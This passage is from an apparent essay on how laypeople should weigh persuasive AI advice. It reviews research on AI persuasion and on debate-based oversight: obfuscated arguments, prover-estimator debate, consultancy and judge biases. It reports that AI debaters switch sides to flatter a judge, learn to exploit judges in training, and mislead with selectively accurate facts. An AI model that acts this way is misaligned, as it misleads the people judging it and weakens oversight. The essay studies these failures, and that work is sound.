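| Ordinary laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters improved slightly at most, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. They had written about 54 words per reply and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

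Much of the AI's lead seems to come from how fast it can write, which is a problem for Goldman's inference from performance to expertise. Fast writing may partly reflect knowledge, since a writer needs something to say. But a person who knew just as much and typed at normal speed would look less expert, and the panel should not count her typing speed against her.

AI is not always more persuasive than other methods. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment with 5,267 people in which conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet were no more persuasive than 30-to-60-second campaign advertisements. The effects of AI persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the contest again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders'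 effect was no longer detectable.

Greater persuasiveness lowers the likelihood ratio only if the AI also wins more often when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment by having ordinary people and GPT-5 argue for assigned answers. On the final question, people won 65 percent of the time when they were right and 33 percent when they were wrong, a ratio of about 2. GPT-5 won 78 percent of the time when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.2. People's truth advantage was not statistically significantly larger than GPT-5's, so this is weak evidence by itself. But it agrees with the quiz, where Claude's arguments were also more persuasive than people's and less informative.

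The people in this experiment were particularly bad at arguing for false answers they had judged wrong, winning only 26 percent of the time. People often give themselves away when they defend a position they don't believe, and laypeople who are used to judging other people may rely on this without knowing it. GPT-5 gave itself away less often, and it never conceded in 702 conversations.

### Whether persuasion through evidence is reassuring

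AI seems to persuade mostly by giving people information, which is somewhat reassuring because many people feared it would exploit psychological weaknesses. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), an earlier study by some of the researchers behind the conspiracy experiments above, conversations with a chatbot that presented counterevidence reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This challenged the view that facts can't change believers' minds. According to ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, later research found that the factual content of the AI's replies accounted for most of the effect. The effect also persisted when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

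The optimistic argument is that arguments for true claims should win more often, because people respond to evidence and there is usually more and better evidence for true claims than for false ones. The first premise has good support. The second is probably right if "evidence" means everything that bears on the question. But an AI adviser shows the listener only a selection of that evidence, and a large body of facts contains enough material for a persuasive selection on many sides of many questions.

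In the conspiracy experiments, most of what standard GPT-4o said in favour of the theories was accurate. Even in the quarter of its conversations with the highest accuracy scores, it raised belief in the theories by 9.7 points. Telling the model to use only accurate claims reduced its effect considerably but did not remove it. A model can mention that officials destroyed some records and leave out that they do so every year. A listener who responds sensibly to that evidence ends up further from the truth, as with Yudkowsky's example of a report on coin flips that lists only the heads.

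People's responsiveness to evidence is still valuable, because someone with better evidence can correct them. That would be much harder if they responded only to charm. An adviser that tries to select facts fairly will also mostly do them good. But this benefit depends on whether the adviser is trying to be fair, and listeners can't tell that from how convincing it is. In these experiments, the public found the AI convincing whichever side the researchers assigned it.

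Most chatbots have no secret instructions to mislead, and left to themselves they would usually argue against a conspiracy theory. Critics might therefore object that the experiments are unrepresentative. This difference is a good reason to trust most chatbots more than the experimental AI, but it concerns which side a chatbot chooses, which is separate evidence from how well it argues. Even if the adviser is sincere, the experiments give the panel little reason to shift its judgement further because the adviser argued impressively.

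### Moral arguments with factual premises

The adviser's argument about cockroaches is partly factual. Whether there is a real chance that cockroaches can suffer depends a good deal on their nervous systems and behaviour, and how slowly the poison kills is entirely a matter of fact. Results about factual persuasion therefore apply fairly directly to these premises. The residents know little about insect nerves, nobody will tell them the next morning which claims were right, and the adviser can cite findings faster than they can take them in. Under similar conditions, Jones and colleagues found almost no advantage for the truth.

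It is harder to say what the experiments imply about the premise that any real chance of suffering deserves some weight. Jones and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend to subjects such as politics and ethics, where people hold strong views that are part of their identity. Such views are probably harder to shift, but in the everyday moral dilemmas described earlier, a few sentences of AI advice moved people in either direction.

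If confidence protects true beliefs more than false ones in ethics too, residents could put some trust in their resistance to a bad moral premise. I expect the protection to be weaker in ethics. A confident person who is right about the sourdough starter can do the doubling and show that the AI is wrong. But someone who believes that only human suffering matters can apply that view consistently and never meet a calculation that disproves it. The residents could test the view against other cases, such as the suffering of dogs, but a skilled arguer could accept that it doesn't matter or find a reason to treat dogs differently.

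Moral reframing did poorly in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, though the study covered political issues and not moral dilemmas. If facts also move people more than appeals to values do in moral dilemmas, a model trained to be persuasive may learn to devote most of its words to facts. The residents could then spend the evening on insect nerves and hardly discuss whether a small chance of suffering gives a creature any claim on the city's budget. They might leave feeling that the evidence had settled the question, even though they had barely examined this moral premise.

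Somebody else can at least check the factual premises. An entomologist could go through the adviser's 37 claims, strike out the false ones and add the findings it left out. The residents would then have a much better basis for judging how likely cockroaches are to suffer, but they would still have to decide how much that likelihood should matter.

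## Having a second AI argue the other side

The panel could also get its objections from another AI. The city would run a second copy of the adviser and tell it to argue that cockroaches deserve no weight at all. The residents would hear an opponent that was trained on the same material as the adviser and can reply just as fast. Researchers developed this procedure, called AI debate, because people may have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Most tests of it have used questions with known answers, and these give some idea of how strongly a win suggests that the winning side is right.

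### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the procedure as a game:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. Only one side can win, and each tries to be that side.

In their example, someone asks where to go on vacation. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that Bali is out because the person's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one gives up because it has nothing left to say that it expects would change the judge's mind. A judge who stopped earlier could have been confident and wrong. Each system raises only the objection it thinks most damaging, rather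 than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the quality of the beaches. If both are good at this, the judge can assume that the objections nobody raised were weaker.

The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system's best way to win is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can, because its opponent would expose any lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether the premise holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

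Counting prime numbers shows how the premise can hold even when the judge is far less capable than the debaters. Suppose one system overstates the number of primes below a million. It then has to give a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and the opponent identifies which. They repeat the process with that half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

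A debate could also narrow down some of the smaller claims in the adviser's argument about cockroaches in this way. If the opponent denies that cockroaches react to injury, the two systems may end up disputing the reported result of one experiment, which a resident can look up. But the opponent could attack the premise that a real chance of suffering deserves some weight. The systems might then argue about cases such as dogs, lettuces and newborn babies without reaching a statement that the residents can reliably judge. Even on factual questions, a dishonest debater may be able to hide its mistake in an argument too long for anyone to check.

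Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur at the board game Go who watches two professionals play. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can infer that the winner is probably the better player. This is very close to Goldman's inference from dialectical superiority to expertise. The comparison is imperfect because the amateur can tell who won by counting the score under the rules of Go, while the winner of a debate about cockroaches depends only on the judge's opinion. A judge who is easy to fool can therefore award the win to the wrong side.

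Debate between two copies of the same model at least matches the arguers in skill. How strongly a win indicates that the winner is right then depends on how much being right helps a debater win, which the experiments below try to measure.

### Debates about a text the judge couldn't see

Irving and colleagues' own experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed by revealing individual pixels to a judge. The judge was a simple program that received only those pixels. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The debating programs could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't falsify them. Irving and colleagues note that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

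In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first experiments with human judges and written arguments. They asked people hard questions about long passages and gave them one or two rounds of arguments for opposite answers. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate.

A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters had read the whole passage, while the judges relied mostly on what the debaters quoted from it. The judges could also ask questions, and they gave a probability for each answer instead of picking one, so a judge who had learned little could express uncertainty. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, in which one debater argues unopposed. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in the human consultancies occurred because the consultant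 had obscured the relevant evidence. Obscuring evidence is much harder when an opponent can quote it.

Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges under similar conditions. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. In a debate, the side that is right also gains skill and gets better at finding the passage that refutes its opponent, whereas more persuasive arguers tend to mislead people more when no one argues the other side.

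Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tried tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters could, such as questions in mathematics and logic. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, but did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This suggests much of debate's earlier success came from bringing hidden evidence to the judge. A quotation from the passage is exoteric, in Goldman's terms, because the judge can understand it and trust that it is genuine. Judges therefore had some direct justification for their answers and did not need to rely on which debater seemed better informed.

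The panel's factual questions resemble these tasks because the residents haven't read the research on insect nerves. Two systems that could quote it, with software to confirm that the quotations were genuine, might help them a lot. But no quotation would settle whether a creature's suffering deserves some weight.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges who already had strong opinions about COVID-19. 34 had mainstream views and 34 were sceptics. Each judge said whether a specific claim was true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. The judge then went through three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing for an assigned side, and answered again. The models could cite relevant scientific sources.

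Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancies. The difference came mostly from people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell by more than seven points after a consultancy. When these judges had given the right answer and a lone AI argued against it, they kept it only 39.5 percent of the time. Sceptics improved after both procedures, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. It is a little surprising that sceptics did no worse with a lone AI, and this suggests that the harm from a one-sided argument depends on the listener.

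These figures show how strongly a judge's agreement with the AI indicates that the AI is right. Before a consultancy, the judge held the AI's position in 62 percent of the sessions in which the AI was right and 39 percent of those in which it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Afterwards, the judge agreed with the AI in 84 percent and 63 percent of those sessions, a ratio of about 1.3. Listening to a lone AI made people's agreement with it less informative, as in the quiz with Claude described earlier. Debate had the opposite effect, raising the ratio for judges' verdicts from 1.7 to 2.3, if judges err equally often on true and false claims.

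So debate helped these judges rather than leaving them to be swayed by the better speaker, even though half of them held views that the evidence contradicted. But they were judging claims that scientific papers could settle, and they began with enough knowledge to be right nearly two times in three, while the residents might begin with less.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten topics that most people know little about. These included nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs, supersonic airliners, images of black holes and mirror molecules, which are mirror-image versions of the molecules found in living things. Each topic had ten specific questions, each with one true and one false statement. For example, participants had to say whether the United States banned supersonic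 passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market, or funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable.

Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words, and in each round saw the other's new argument only after writing its own. The researchers recruited participants online and told them not to look anything up. A participant chose one of the two statements, read a debate and chose again. Other participants were assigned to a consultancy instead, in which they questioned a single copy of Claude that argued for an assigned statement. Nobody took part more than once.

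| Procedure | People | Right before | Right after | Went from wrong to right | Went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people |

About a quarter of the people who read a debate changed their answer, and most of those changes were corrections. People who talked to a lone consultant changed their minds more often, but those changes were for the worse about as often as for the better. They also gained more confidence than people who read debates.

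We can turn these results into likelihood ratios if we assume that judges are as likely to be wrong when one answer is true as when the other is. After a debate, a judge would then choose a given answer 57.6 percent of the time if it is true and 42.4 percent if it is false, a ratio of about 1.36. After a consultancy, the figures are 48.8 and 51.3 percent, a ratio of about 0.95, so the verdict is no evidence for the chosen answer and may even be slight evidence against it.

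Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the city should give cockroaches weight. She misses the debate and hears only that a neighbour who watched it sided with the cockroaches. If the neighbour is as reliable as the judges in this experiment, the resident's odds go from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.36, or 0.34, and her belief rises to about 25 percent. If the neighbour had reached the same verdict after a consultancy, her belief would be 19 percent. The five-point rise after the debate is more than the one point she should have moved when the AI adviser beat a weaker human opponent in the earlier invented example, but it is hardly enough to decide a contract.

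Even that figure is uncertain, because there were only 92 judges. The true accuracy after a debate could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 67 percent, which gives ratios from 0.9 to 2.0 and would put the resident between 18 and 34 percent. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but that group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final accuracy could easily be chance.

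The choice of questions may also have favoured the honest debater. In all ten topics, the true position was that people had achieved the thing in question. The honest debater could therefore name an example, such as Concorde, while its opponent had to explain the example away. In one debate the researchers reproduce, the dishonest side argues that nobody can ban "something that doesn't functionally exist", which anyone who has heard of Concorde will find hard to accept. Neither side of the cockroach question can cite such a concrete example.

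On the other hand, a ratio of 1.36 may understate the debates' effect. Before reading them, the judges were right only 41.3 percent of the time, a ratio of 0.70, so a resident would have done better to believe the opposite of what they said. The debates made their opinions slightly helpful, even though the judges read only 600 words of argument and could not ask questions. To test for more general learning, the researchers also asked 89 other people a different question on the same topic after the debate. These people were right 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent on the original question beforehand, but this difference could be due to chance. Combining several judges' verdicts produced better results still, as a later section describes.

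### When another AI does the judging

A city with many contracts to settle might also use an AI as the judge. Carro and colleagues tested AI judges on the same debates, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that could have been chance, and that of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The larger models probably had most of this information already, so the debates added less and could still lead them away from right answers.

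Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. Another copy of the same model, acting as a critic, then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. Unlike the debaters in the other experiments, neither copy had to defend a view it didn't hold.

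Debate worked better than hearing only from the proposer in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what it had heard. One of these judges did its own checking for 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but for only 16 to 31 percent with one. Elasky and colleagues say such judges treat the critic's disagreement as testimony.

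Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers admit, but the pattern fits Goldman's distinction between direct and indirect justification. The judges that benefited used the critic's objection to find something they could verify, while those that only noted who disagreed with whom gained nothing. The residents could likewise check the opponent's objection that the adviser has contradicted itself or left out a study. If the objection is that the adviser has misunderstood how insect nerves work, they can only decide whether to believe it.

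In the pairings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases whether they read the whole debate or only the opening statements. One good objection was enough, and the rebuttals added almost nothing. This fits poorly with Goldman's idea of dialectical superiority, which depends on rebuttals. Rebuttals may matter more in ethics, where a single objection seldom settles a question, but Elasky and colleagues did not test that.

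Weak judges may also do better if the two systems stop competing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a procedure in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. With the weakest AI judges, it did 6.3 percent better than debate on average, but with stronger judges it did about 3 percent worse. The suggested explanation is that a weak judge can follow an agreement more easily than it can choose between two sophisticated opponents. The procedure might therefore suit residents who are tired at the end of an evening. But two copies of one model would probably take the same position on cockroaches, so they might agree quickly and give the residents only the position that model started with.

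Defenders of debate can reasonably object that none of these experiments tests the original proposal. Irving and colleagues wanted to train models through debate to teach them that lying is a losing strategy, whereas most of the debaters here were ordinary chatbots following instructions. Carro and colleagues mention some early results on training, including a study in which training with a weak AI judge made debaters more accurate in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's mistakes. If a debater can win by exploiting the judge, training will make it better at that too, and practice against thousands of panels would teach it which misleading arguments persuade them.

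### Moral debates with no answer key

The experiments so far measured accuracy. Researchers can't measure that on a disputed moral question, but they can still study what makes a debater win. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did so in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, an earlier study from the same group. They collected moral dilemmas and other contested questions, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They put each question to four models several times and in different words, kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated one another in front of a judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model instructed to be objective.

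#### Sincere debaters won more often

All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a win is some evidence of what the winning model believes, which helps the audience if the model's beliefs tend to be true.

Debate doesn't help very much, though. Suppose the invented adviser from earlier, whose beliefs are right 80 percent of the time, argues against a second AI, and the side the adviser believes wins 60 percent of the debates. The true side then wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56 percent of the time, and the likelihood ratio is 56/44, or about 1.27. A resident who started at 20 percent would move to 24 percent. The residents would learn far more from an honest statement of the adviser's view, which has a ratio of 4, so a debate is useful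 mainly when they can't trust the adviser to give one.

The sincere debaters may also have won because they were telling the judge what it already believed. Like the debaters, the judge was a chatbot, and it probably shared many of their beliefs, since some of the questions were as easy as whether a judge should take a bribe. When both sides wrote their statements at the same time, it sided with the same position in 84.5 percent of the debates on a given question, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues conclude that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. The residents would judge the same way if most of them made up their minds before the debate began.

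#### Insincere arguments looked better

The researchers also asked another model, GPT-5, to compare arguments that the same debater had made for and against its own belief. They didn't tell GPT-5 which were which. It rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

This finding is the most troubling for anyone who judges an argument by how good it seems. If it holds for human readers, a resident who carefully scored each argument for clarity and evidence would tend to favour the side the model thinks is wrong. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and leads to more elaborate stories, although they doubt that this applies to AI in the way it does to people. Perhaps the weaker position needs more support. The more convincing side was often not the one with the higher marks, so the cue depends on whether the panel asks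 which side persuaded it or which side argued better.

GPT-5 may have its own preferences, and no people rated these arguments. The result would also matter less if the models' moral beliefs were no more accurate than chance.

#### The debaters chose the side the judge seemed to favour

Before some of the debates, the researchers described the judge to a model as someone who would probably disagree with it, and asked it to choose a side to defend. For example, they told a model that put duty before revenge that the judge was a vindictive person who approved of vigilantes. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched sides when they had no information about the judge.

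The models had instructions to win, so this was a sensible tactic, and an adviser without such instructions may behave better. But it shows that a model's choice of side can be weak evidence of its view when it has information about its audience, and an adviser might infer from the residents' questions that most of them pity the cockroaches. Assigning the sides prevents this kind of flattery, but it also removes the evidence that an honest choice would provide. The city could still get that evidence by first asking the model for its view in a separate conversation that includes nothing about the residents, and then assigning sides for the debate.

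#### The second speaker had an advantage

When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won more often than chance would explain in all but one of the pairings. The second speaker can answer everything the first has said in that round, and nobody can answer its last statement. A listener who counts unanswered points will therefore judge the second speaker to be the better debater because of the speaking order.

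Order can matter even when both arguments are complete before the judge sees them. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave AI judges legal arguments for both sides of 15 real appeals on which the human judges had disagreed. Reversing the order of the two sides changed the verdict in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the model. This bias is easier to fix than the others. The panel could hold the debate twice, with the order reversed, and count a win only if the same side wins both times, or it could have both sides write their statements at the same time.

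### Whether people agree on which argument is better

The appeals also show why the debaters should be equally skilled. Suttle and Lillis had four models write the arguments and assigned the models to sides at random, so a judge that looked only at the merits would have picked each model about half the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the judge.

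They also showed two law graduates pairs of arguments, written by different models for the same side of the same case, and asked which was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance. Both arguments in a pair supported the same party, so the graduates can't have disagreed because they had different views about who should win the case.

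Suppose one argument in each pair is in fact better, and the graduates are equally good at spotting it and make their mistakes independently. To agree on 56 percent of the pairs, each would have to be right about two-thirds of the time (0.67² + 0.33² is about 0.56). If they tend to make the same mistakes, they must be right less often than that. The graduates had legal training and were reading arguments in their own field, so residents judging arguments about insect ethics would presumably do no better.

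The comparison was hard because all four models were capable and many of the pairs may have been nearly equal in quality, in which case even excellent judges would often disagree. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall, as the AI judges did, so they weren't judging entirely at random. But neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges seem to have responded to something that people with legal training did not value.

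Two equally skilled copies of an AI adviser would often argue nearly equally well. A resident who leaves the debate sure that one side argued better should therefore ask another listener, who may be just as sure that the other side did.

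## Changing the argument so that faults can be found

Listeners who can't agree on which of two arguments is better may still agree that a particular claim in one of them is false. The panel could ask for arguments in a form that makes such claims easier to spot. It could have the adviser split its case into small claims, and it could check the logic by computer or limit the adviser to accurate statements. The panel could also have the adviser argue the opposite case to other people, and then compare the effects of the two arguments.

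### Splitting the argument into small claims

The adviser talked all evening, but its case comes down to four claims.

| Claim | Kind | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The poison takes several days to kill | Factual | Anyone who watches a treated kitchen |
| There is a real chance that cockroaches can suffer | Factual | Specialists in insect nerves and behaviour, up to a point |
| If there is a real chance that a creature can suffer, its suffering deserves some weight | Moral | Nobody whose verdict the whole panel has reason to accept |
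| The conclusion follows from the premises | Inference | Any patient person, or a computer |

The specialists can only partly check the second claim. They can report how injured cockroaches behave, but which behaviour would be a sign of suffering is partly a philosophical question.

A list like this shows the residents where to take each doubt, but it doesn't settle the moral premise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper about checking AI safety research, points out that when a hard question of judgment is split up, some of the parts will also be questions of judgment on which experts disagree. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, which seems true here. Residents who were arguing about whether cockroaches matter can now ask whether a small chance of suffering is enough for an animal to matter, and check their answers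 by applying them to crabs and fish.

People who check claims one by one can miss what the speaker left out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had AI judges compare answers with a reference text. On two sets of questions where a good answer had to be complete, judges did worse checking the answer claim by claim than judging it as a whole. When they instead looked for each of the reference's claims in the answer, they did 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points better on one of those sets than when they judged the answer as a whole. So an entomologist checking the adviser's claims should first list the main findings on insect pain herself, then see which ones the adviser never mentioned.

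A claim-by-claim check can also make judges more hesitant without making them better at telling when to hesitate. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied AI judges that picked a side when the evidence conflicted, even though they could have said that it conflicted. Having them break down the evidence first corrected at most about half of these verdicts. By one count, it removed 17 unjustified one-sided verdicts but added 11 unjustified verdicts of "conflicting".

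#### Faults hidden among many steps

Splitting an argument works badly when there are too many pieces. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a problem they called obfuscated arguments, which they had seen in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could argue for a wrong answer through a long series of steps that each looked plausible. The honest debater knew the argument contained a mistake but couldn't say where.

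*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can say that it is prime, divide the range of possible factors into intervals and claim that each one contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can find out which. The opponent can only guess, whereas in the earlier example of counting primes it could recount each half of the range.

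Such an argument looks much like a long honest one to a judge. The judge checks a few steps and finds them correct, while one debater says there is an error somewhere and the other denies it. The panel could face the same problem if the adviser took fifty steps to get from nerve cells to the city budget.

A spot check helps more when many steps of an argument would have to be wrong for its conclusion to fail. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine a claim that people would accept if most of the published papers on it were correct and supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers and a debater says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, the debater must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random has about a one in four chance of finding an error. But if the debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, one error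 is enough to overturn it, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

This difference greatly affects how strongly a resident should believe the claim. Suppose that the resident starts at 20 percent, that the debater's list is accurate whenever the claim is true, and that an expert checks ten of the supporting papers at random and finds nothing wrong. With 66 supporting papers, the chance that the expert would find nothing wrong if the claim were false is at most 4 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 25, and the resident should move to 86 percent or more. With 50 supporting papers, that chance could be as high as 80 percent, in which case the ratio is 1.25 and the resident should move only to 24 percent.

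#### An opponent that doesn't have to find the fault

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve the problem by giving the opponent an easier job. Their procedure, called prover-estimator debate, works roughly like this:

1. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and splits its case into smaller claims.
2. A second AI, the estimator, says how probable each claim is.
3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn.
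4. They continue until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge.
5. In each round, the prover gains points if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error, and gains more for a larger error.

Suppose that one of ten claims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate was off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the fault again among ten smaller claims, the next estimate will be off by about one point. The prover gains very little, and the estimator defeats the argument without finding the fault.

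Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only if it knows the answers to its own smaller claims and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. For example, if two-thirds of the papers on a question support a claim, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting papers would have to fail to overturn it.

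The procedure rejects some correct arguments that depend delicately on many steps, because it can't tell them from obfuscated ones. It is also still theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work. They corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

Li and colleagues offer a simpler version. The opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the arguer loses, or picks one claim to pursue. If the opponent chooses at random with the right probabilities, it has at least a 1 in ρ chance of landing on a false claim in each round. If ρ is 4 and the debate has three rounds, the opponent has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a dishonest arguer in each debate. Repeating the debate about 190 times would give a 95 percent chance of catching the arguer at least once. By comparison, if the arguer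 made 99 claims at every level, checking them all would take almost a million checks.

This method might suit the adviser's claim that there is a real chance that cockroaches can suffer, which could rest on many separate findings, none of them decisive. The residents can find the moral premise without searching through other steps. But these proofs treat human judgment of the last small claim as correct, and the panel can't assume that when the premise is disputed.

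#### Narrowing a disagreement

In the consensus procedure mentioned earlier, two AI consultants look for the premise, step or subquestion that their disagreement depends on, and either can adopt the other's answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026) tested this procedure on 620 expert-level questions on which the consultants initially disagreed. The consultants discussed each question for up to five turns before a weaker AI judge answered it.

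| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two separate cases, with no discussion | 57.0% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

These figures suggest that narrowing a dispute works much better than debating it, but the judges rarely had to choose between competing answers. The consultants reached agreement on at least 96 percent of the questions, and one judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy therefore mostly measured how often the consultants had agreed on the right answer. Someone who knew which consultant in each pair was better could have been right 64.6 percent of the time by adopting that consultant's first answer, without any discussion.

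One consultant, GPT-4o, switched sides about 86 percent of the time when its answer was right and 87 percent of the time when its answer was wrong, according to the study's counts. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so its concessions were almost no evidence of who was right.

The study calls it an "agreement trap" when both consultants settle on a wrong answer, which from outside looks the same as settling on a right one. The panel could test how readily its AIs give in to each other by having them discuss questions with known answers. If the two AIs trace the cockroach dispute to whether a small chance of suffering is enough, that helps the residents. If the AIs then say they agree on the answer, the residents should still consider the question themselves, without giving weight to that agreement.

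### Checking the logic by computer

A proof checker is a program that accepts an argument, written in a formal language, only if every step follows from the stated assumptions. Such programs now check a good deal of AI mathematics. Lean FRO, the organisation behind the checker Lean, reported in January 2026 that people and AI systems had together proved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and written the proofs in Lean. A reader who trusts the checker needs to understand only the definitions and what the theorem states, and doesn't have to find the proof convincing.

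Philosophers' arguments can go through the same process. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) uses the checker Isabelle on an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argues that anyone who acts for a purpose must consider that purpose good. Pursuing any purpose requires freedom and well-being, so the agent must claim a right to them. Gewirth concludes that every agent has this right. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found and fixed some minor faults, after which the argument was valid. They say that they aren't defending Gewirth's theory or comparing it with others.

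*Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) reports a similar exercise with the logician Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. Its author used Isabelle and Lean, with help from Claude. An atheist can accept that the theorems follow from Gödel's axioms but reject the axioms.

In the pest control case, a checker would accept the step from the two premises about suffering to the claim that cockroaches' suffering deserves some weight. But the adviser's conclusion, that the city should give it weight when picking a contract, doesn't follow without another premise, such as that cities should take account of everything that deserves weight. Some residents may accept that cockroaches matter a little but think that housing budgets are for people. Once the missing premise is listed, they can see that it is the one they reject. *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca* (2020) uses Isabelle to examine an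 argument with a similar gap, that deploying climate engineering is undesirable because it is morally wrong. The unstated premise is that whatever is morally wrong is undesirable.

The weak point is the translation into formal language. Suppose the evidence supports a one-in-a-thousand chance that cockroaches suffer, while a resident would accept the moral premise only for chances above one in ten. The phrase "a real chance" can cover both. If the translator uses one symbol for the phrase throughout, the computer will accept an argument that relies on two different meanings of it.

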